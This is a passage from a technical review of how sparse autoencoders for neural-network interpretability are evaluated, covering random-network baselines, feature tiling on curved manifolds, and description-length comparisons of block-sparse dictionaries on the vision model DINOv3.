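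This is weak evidence against the score, because the test does not follow from the theorem. The theorem is about the best dictionary within given limits and does not apply to any two trained SAEs, one of which can be better than the other in L0, error and mixing at once. Within a single width and design, a lower L0 also nearly always means a higher error, so most pairs in the test probably compare a wide SAE with a narrow one. A figure of 0.89 would then mostly mean that wide SAEs get better interpretability scores. That agrees with the results of *CE-Bench*, and *Feature Hedging* gives a reason why latents in wide dictionaries might actually be less mixed. The paper itself describes its audit as evidence of misalignment, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

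### SAEs trained on random networks

Random networks provide a more direct test of automated interpretability scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. If high scores showed that an SAE had found what a network learned, scores should be lower for the random copies, which have learned nothing.

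Some copies had their weights from before training. Others had every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input. Another control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which left almost nothing for an SAE to find.

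A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the latent fires. For the larger Pythia models, random networks scored close to the trained one, while the control scored near chance. Several other measures, including the variance explained, followed a similar pattern.

Latents in random networks tended to fire on one token or a handful of them, while latents from later layers of trained networks fired on a wider range, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. A latent that fires only on the token "cat" is easy to describe and gets a high score, because the score doesn't account for how hard a property is to compute. A random network can produce such a latent because its activations still carry information about the input token.

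The same results offer some support for SAEs. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE may describe that computation faithfully. In that case the method works, but the score measures something narrower than people assumed. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored noticeably lower than the trained versions, and earlier work on one-layer language models and on models trained on chess found clear differences between trained and random networks.

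Heap and colleagues recommend routinely checking against random baselines and measuring how abstract the latents are. Their own measure of abstractness, the spread of a latent's firing over different tokens, is simple to compute but incomplete, because a latent that fires on many unrelated tokens also scores high. The control with random token vectors did score high on it.

### SAEs with random parts

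*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the language model intact and makes part of the SAE random. One baseline freezes random decoder directions and trains only the encoder. Another freezes a random encoder and trains the decoder and the firing thresholds. A third trains the decoder directions but keeps each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. On layer 12 of Gemma the SAEs had 73,728 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. These are the paper's headline figures:

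| Measure | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probes with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The paper concludes that these measures cannot be used to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The small gaps in interpretability, probes and edits support this conclusion.

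The baselines are less random than they sound, though. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so it can still learn a lot. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent fires, and the automated interpretability score depends only on that. A high score with a frozen decoder is therefore unsurprising, but it shows that the score doesn't measure whether a latent's direction is right. This matters to anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour by adding that direction.

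Reconstruction separates the trained SAE from the baselines better than the table suggests. The baselines leave 21 percent of the variance unexplained and the trained SAE leaves 15 percent, so the baselines' error is 40 percent larger. At the same width and L0, both the older scoring method and description length would rank the trained SAE first. A random dictionary would need more active latents, and so more bits, to match the trained SAE's error.

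### When the right L0 is not enough

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also contains a harder test on artificial data, with 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 features present per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, so all the directions could be perpendicular. In the harder test, every SAE has the correct width and L0, and a feature counts as recovered if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

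When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67 percent of the variance, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. The paper suggests that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves training less freedom to find other solutions.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE designs had the same width and target L0, and each explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most frequent. A score based on L0 and distortion therefore could not have distinguished TopK from the others.

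The entropy formula might do better here because it also depends on how often each latent fires. With the paper's distribution of frequencies, the on-off entropies of the true features add up to about 140 bits per input. If 3,200 latents shared the same L0 equally, the total would be about 175 bits. A dictionary of wrong latents would therefore have a longer description if they fired more evenly than the true features, but a shorter one, and so a better score, if they fired less evenly. One would have to measure the firing rates to know which is the case.

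Other results suggest that the problem isn't confined to this artificial dataset, which has one active feature for every five dimensions. A defender of SAEs could object that this is unusually crowded, since an L0 of 160 in Gemma 2 2B means about one for every 14. But Choi and colleagues' artificial data had about one for every 13, and TopK recovery there also collapsed once the number of features was large enough. BatchTopK and Matryoshka also failed in *SynthSAEBench*, as described earlier under absorption.

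### Equal error, different information

Two SAEs can have the same L0 and reconstruction error and still lose different information, because squared error only measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* with a two-dimensional example. Two reconstructions have the same L0 and the same total error, but one distorts the first coordinate and the other distorts the second. A linear probe for a property that depends on the first coordinate therefore works better on the reconstruction that distorts the second, and vice versa.

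He then trained pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 31. One SAE in each pair minimised squared error as usual. The other had an extra loss term that compared the predictions of linear probes fitted to the original activations with those of probes fitted to the reconstructions. In three pairs, the extra term reduced the difference between the predictions by 10.6 to 11.4 percent and changed the reconstruction error by less than a third of a percent.

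The gain is an average over possible probes, some of which got worse. It also applies to probes that are refitted after reconstruction, whereas GPT-2's later layers have fixed weights and may need the information in its original form. Deshpande therefore tested GPT-2 itself on the reconstructions. Its predictions on ordinary text were on average no worse with the new SAEs than with the standard ones, but it was worse at identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. The new SAEs therefore preserved more for probes but lost more of what GPT-2 uses for this task, and the reconstruction error did not reflect this loss.

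Both SAEs in a pair have the same width and nearly the same L0, so their description lengths are nearly equal. Setting the tolerance on the model's loss instead of the reconstruction error should bring the score closer to what later layers use, but both SAEs here would still have passed if that loss were averaged over ordinary text. Catching the difference would require a tolerance set for the particular task, and that requires knowing beforehand which tasks matter.

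## Features with several dimensions, and a description-length comparison on a vision model

Most of the tests on artificial data treated each feature as a single direction that is present more or less strongly. Some properties don't fit this description, such as the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations lie roughly on a circle with neighbouring days side by side. Describing a position on the circle takes two directions, but a latent has only one, so an SAE often gives each stretch of the circle its own latent. Researchers call this *tiling*.

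L0 favours tiling, and each latent can look interpretable. For example, a latent that fires on Wednesday is easy to label, but it does not show that the days form a circle. Description length does not reliably detect tiling either. It has still been used to compare SAEs with dictionaries whose units each have several directions, and those dictionaries gave shorter descriptions on a vision model.

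### How a circle turns into separate latents

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied curved features of this kind, which they call manifolds. They found manifolds in Llama for days, ages, temperatures and colours. To check that the model uses these shapes, they moved its activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

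Latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs four to cover a plane, one for each direction along two axes. Two of the four are active at almost every point on the circle. If each latent instead covers one tile of the circle, only one is active at a time, which halves what the feature adds to L0. The average L1 norm also falls from 1.27 to about 1 for a circle of radius 1. The error is about 5 percent of the feature's variance with eight tiles and 0.6 percent with 24.

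Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole feature. In *shattering*, different latents fire on different parts of it, with hardly any overlap. In *dilution*, many overlapping latents share the feature and no small group accounts for it. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, TopK SAEs came closest to capture at an L0 of about 4. They shattered the shapes at lower L0 and diluted them at higher L0.

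They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama. Reconstructions of a feature kept improving as they added latents, well past the number of dimensions the feature occupies, so they classify these SAEs as diluting. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. That is not obviously a bad description, since a decade and a digit are easier to read than a position on a curve.

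Tiling could explain some complaints about SAEs. Two training runs may divide the same circle at different points, which would make their latents look unstable. Strengthening a single latent pushes the activation off the circle instead of along it, which may be why steering with one latent often works poorly.

Researchers can sometimes work out after training which latents represent parts of the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other, then looked for groups with strong links of either kind. This recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing decoder directions worked much less well, because latents for distant parts of a circle need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues consider their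 method a workaround, since latents that respond to several features blur the groups.

### When tiling crowds out rarer features

A curved feature can take more and more latents as the dictionary grows. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when these latents come at the expense of features that the SAE has not yet found. Their model assumes that every latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to dividing N latents among the features so as to minimise

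Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is its number of latents, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when the feature is present. If every feature is a simple on-off direction, one latent is enough for each, and the SAE learns the N most common features.

For curved features, they suppose that the loss falls as n^(−β) and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller, further tiles on common features save more than new latents for rare ones, and the number of features grows only as

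N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where just the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They measured a β of about 0.05 for artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. To estimate α, they sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their model is −(1+α), so these measurements would make α negative, and the harmful case could then not occur. The evidence is weak either way, because latents may not match features one to one.

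A stronger reason for optimism is that the spheres were hollow, so the feature always had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, enough to cover both sides of each axis. They used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, where a strong activation can cross the thresholds of several neighbouring tiles at once, which probably makes tiling less useful. The result is less certain for TopK SAEs, because changing the overall strength leaves the ranking of the latents much the same. TopK SAEs did divide the space by angle in Bhalla and colleagues' plots for the days of the week.

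Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with nearly parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, the neighbours were all dead. In an SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1, a larger share of latents had a close neighbour, though some could be duplicates.

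### The bits needed for a tiled circle

Suppose a feature lies on a circle and always has the same strength. With tiles, the sender only has to specify which tile is active, while a single unit that spans the plane requires two coordinates. The table compares the bits needed for the position alone, at equal error. The last column uses the Gaussian formula explained below. The figures are calculated from the geometry of a circle, not measured in an experiment.

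| Tiles | Error, share of variance | Bits with tiles | Bits with two coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 5% | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 4.6 | 7.5 |

Tiling gives the shorter description every time, because the two coordinates can describe any point in the plane, including points off the circle that never occur. A code that sent only the angle would do as well as the tiles, but its designer would have to know beforehand that the feature is a circle.

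Coding the tiles jointly would barely change this. If the feature is present on 1 percent of tokens, coding eight tiles separately takes 0.1109 bits per token to identify which one fires, if any. A joint code that first encodes whether the feature is present and then which tile fires takes 0.1108 bits. A joint code can save more when latents overlap, as in dilution.

The result changes if the feature fills the plane. For points in a round Gaussian cloud, two coordinates need about 4.3 bits at an error of 5 percent, and by rate-distortion theory no code can reach that error with fewer bits. So description length favours tiles when the feature is a thin curve and the whole plane when it is a filled cloud.

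### Dictionaries made of blocks

*Structuring Sparsity*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, replaces single latents with *blocks*, which are groups of b directions that switch on or off together. The dictionary has G blocks, of which k are active. Each of the b coordinates in an active block can take any value, positive or negative. This model is a *block-sparse featurizer*, and with b = 1 it is a kind of SAE.

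The paper tests three versions. The vanilla version keeps the k blocks with the largest overall strength. The Grassmannian version does the same, but makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The Group Lasso version penalizes the blocks' strengths instead of keeping a fixed number of blocks.

The description length has four parts. In the table, d is the length of the activation vector, N is the number of tokens, and δ is the distortion allowed in each direction.

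| Part | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| Which blocks are active | log₂ of the number of ways to choose k blocks from G |
| Position within the active blocks | Σ over blocks of p × Σ over coordinates of ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ) |
| Residual | Σ over d directions of ½ log₂(1 + λ/δ) |
| Dictionary | G × b × (d − b) × ½ log₂ N, divided by N |

Here p is how often a block fires, σ² is the variance of one of its coordinates while it is active, and λ is the variance of the reconstruction error in one direction. As in Ramírez and Sapiro's code, the message includes the error.

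The expression ½ log₂(1 + variance/δ) estimates how many bits it takes to send a number drawn from a bell curve. A coordinate that never varies takes no bits. If δ is 1, a coordinate with a variance of 3 takes one bit and one with a variance of 15 takes two. A block with both of these varying coordinates takes three bits when it is active, or an average of 0.03 bits per token if it is active on 1 percent of tokens.

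The dictionary part counts b(d − b) numbers per block instead of bd, because many sets of directions span the same subspace and the receiver needs only one of them. With 8,192 blocks of four directions, 768 numbers per activation and 100 million tokens, this part takes 3.3 bits per token, compared with 0.8 for blocks of one direction.

### A test with known shapes

The paper first tries the method on artificial data with 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half the features are single directions, and half are curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. Each input is the sum of four features. The test measures how much of each feature's variance its best-matching block reconstructs by itself.

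The three block-sparse versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 that is possible when the true subspaces are known. A TopK SAE scored 0.53. Fel, Kowal and Byun point out in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that the SAE could use its best latents, one for each dimension of the feature, against a single block. For a circle, it could use two.

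Under this rule, tiling counts as a failure. Two tiles cover only part of a circle, even if all the tiles together reconstruct it well, so a score of 0.53 does not mean that the SAE lost half the information. The data also follow exactly the structure that blocks assume, so the test shows that blocks can recover such structure when it exists, but not that real networks contain it.

### Bits on DINOv3

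DINOv3 is a vision model from Meta that learned from images without labels. It cuts an image into patches and produces an activation vector for each patch. In the version used here, each vector has 768 numbers. The paper uses 288 dictionaries trained on the final layer's activations. These dictionaries have 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 active blocks, and block sizes from 1 to 32.

To choose a tolerance, it rounded the activations more and more coarsely and checked how well simple classifiers still worked on them. Image classification and segmentation (labelling each part of an image) hardly suffered until the share of variance preserved, R², fell to about 0.8. Estimating depth needed about 0.9 to keep 95 percent of its accuracy. The paper calculates description lengths at four levels:

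| R² | Distortion, share of variance | Bits for a coordinate of average variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 1.3 |

At the 20 percent level, Grassmannian dictionaries with more than one direction per block took fewer bits than those with only one (b = 1), for every number of blocks and every number of active blocks. The best block size was between two and four, and it fell slightly as the dictionary widened. The paper plots the totals as curves but gives no overall number for the saving.

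The paper reports the same general pattern at the other three distortion levels. The best block size stays near three for the Grassmannian version, but ranges from one (the same as an SAE) to three for the vanilla version. The Group Lasso version tolerates the largest blocks but leaves a larger residual. The minima are shallow, and the paper treats the general preference for moderate blocks as more reliable than any particular size.

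### Whether the comparison is fair

The paper argues that blocks save bits mainly on labels. Choosing 16 blocks from 8,192 takes about 164 bits. With four directions per block, an SAE with the same number of directions and active coordinates must choose 64 latents from 32,768, which takes about 664 bits.

Each of its curves instead holds the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed while the block size changes, so the label bits are the same along the curve. The SAE at the left end has only a quarter as many directions as the dictionary with blocks of four. But larger blocks do better on every Grassmannian curve at the 20 percent level, including the one with the best SAE, so the best block dictionary in the sweep also does better than the best SAE.

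The sweep allows SAEs at most 64 active latents, while blocks can have up to 384 active coordinates. This limit probably matters little at 20 percent distortion, because going from 64 to 128 latents out of 32,768 adds about 540 bits for labels alone. At 1 percent distortion, the residual takes far more bits, and an SAE with more active latents might do better than any in the sweep.

Unlike the usual SAEs, these can have negative latents, so they don't need pairs of latents for opposite directions, but the Grassmannian ones must use the same directions for encoding and decoding. The result therefore compares block sizes within one family of SAEs and does not show that blocks beat the best available SAE.

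The Gaussian formula does not obviously favour blocks. A Gaussian takes more bits to encode than any other distribution with the same variance, so the formula overstates the bits needed to encode activations that lie on a thin curve within a block, as in the example of the circle. If DINOv3 had many such features, the formula would put blocks at a disadvantage. Fel and colleagues describe the activations within a block as dense, connected clouds, which the formula fits much better.

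The treatment of the residual is more likely to help large blocks. In the standard formula, a direction whose variance is below δ takes no bits, because its error is already acceptable. The paper uses the smoother version with the added 1, because the best block size then varies less with δ. This version also assigns bits to errors within the tolerance. If a dictionary explains exactly 80 percent of the variance and its error is spread evenly, the residual takes 384 bits at the 20 percent level. Raising the explained variance to 90 percent reduces this to 225 bits, even though the error was already within the tolerance. Larger blocks reconstruct better, so their residuals take fewer bits, but the smoother version also assigns more bits to the coordinates inside them. Repeating the calculation with the standard formula would show which effect is larger.

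Rounding gives large blocks another small advantage. The residual is calculated before the coordinates are rounded, so it doesn't include the rounding error, which can be up to δ for each active coordinate. This error can add as much as 8 percent to the total distortion allowed with 64 active coordinates, and as much as 33 percent with 256, so the dictionaries are not compared at quite the same accuracy.

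The paper also leaves out the baseline of sending the activation directly, without a dictionary, which by the same formula takes at most 993 bits at the 20 percent level. As in the GPT-2 example, this comparison would show whether the dictionaries compress the activations at all.

### What limits the size of a block

Reconstruction alone always favours larger blocks, because adding a direction cannot make reconstruction worse. The dictionary part barely offsets this, since it grows by only a few bits per token. A direction that a block never uses also adds nothing to the position part.

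The main limit comes from directions that a block uses only a little. Suppose adding a direction to a block would remove error from a part of the residual whose variance is already δ. The sender would then have to transmit one more coordinate whenever the block fires. For a block that fires rarely, this takes fewer bits than leaving the variation in the residual only if the coordinate's variance is more than about 2.5 times δ.

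The paper also measures how many dimensions the blocks use. Its main measure is the *stable rank*, the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along the direction in which they vary most. For example, variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 2. The average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even for blocks with 16 directions. The paper concludes that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional.

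That conclusion depends on the measure, because the stable rank is low whenever one direction dominates, even if many others also matter. The paper's appendix also reports the effective rank, which gives more weight to weaker directions. For vanilla and Grassmannian blocks with 16 directions, it is about 60 to 66 percent of the block size, or roughly ten dimensions. A typical block therefore seems to have a few strong directions and several weaker ones, and "three-dimensional" describes only the strong ones. A block might also combine several related features, which neither measure can rule out.

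Curve detectors in InceptionV1 are the clearest case of one block capturing a whole feature. Individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, while a single block responds to curves in all orientations. As a curve rotates, 59 percent of the block's variance repeats every full turn, 18 percent every half turn, and 12 percent every third of a turn. The half-turn pattern explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down. A control with random noise of the same strength produced almost none of the half-turn and third-of-a-turn patterns.

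In DINOv3, the best single block also identified a class of objects more accurately than the best single SAE latent, and the gap grew with block size. Part of this advantage comes from the test, which used labelled images to choose the best direction within each block, whereas a latent has only one direction.

### What is known about language models

*Structuring Sparsity* suggests that the result probably doesn't carry over directly to language and video, where block sparsity may fit poorly because features may be arranged in hierarchies or change over time. Fel and colleagues similarly write that block sparsity is "unlikely to be the right prior everywhere". In a short forum thread on *Structuring Sparsity*, one reader hoped for an extension to language models. Another objected that blocks still only approximate the shapes, and that reading the shapes from the network's weights would be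 better.

Others have already tried methods with multidimensional units on language models, and *Structuring Sparsity* tests two of these methods on its artificial shapes. SMixAE, which divides the code among small groups of coordinates, scored 0.71, and 0.85 after changes that made it more like a block-sparse featurizer. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, assigns each activation to one region of the space and scored 0.38. Adding several of its regions together raised its score to 0.88. These scores concern only the artificial data, so they don't show which method describes a language model in fewer bits.

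The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama would be a good starting point for such a comparison. They cover five designs and three sparsity levels on the same layer, and several of that layer's curved features are already known. The tolerance would have to be set using language tasks, because the 20 percent used for DINOv3 reflects performance on image classification and segmentation.
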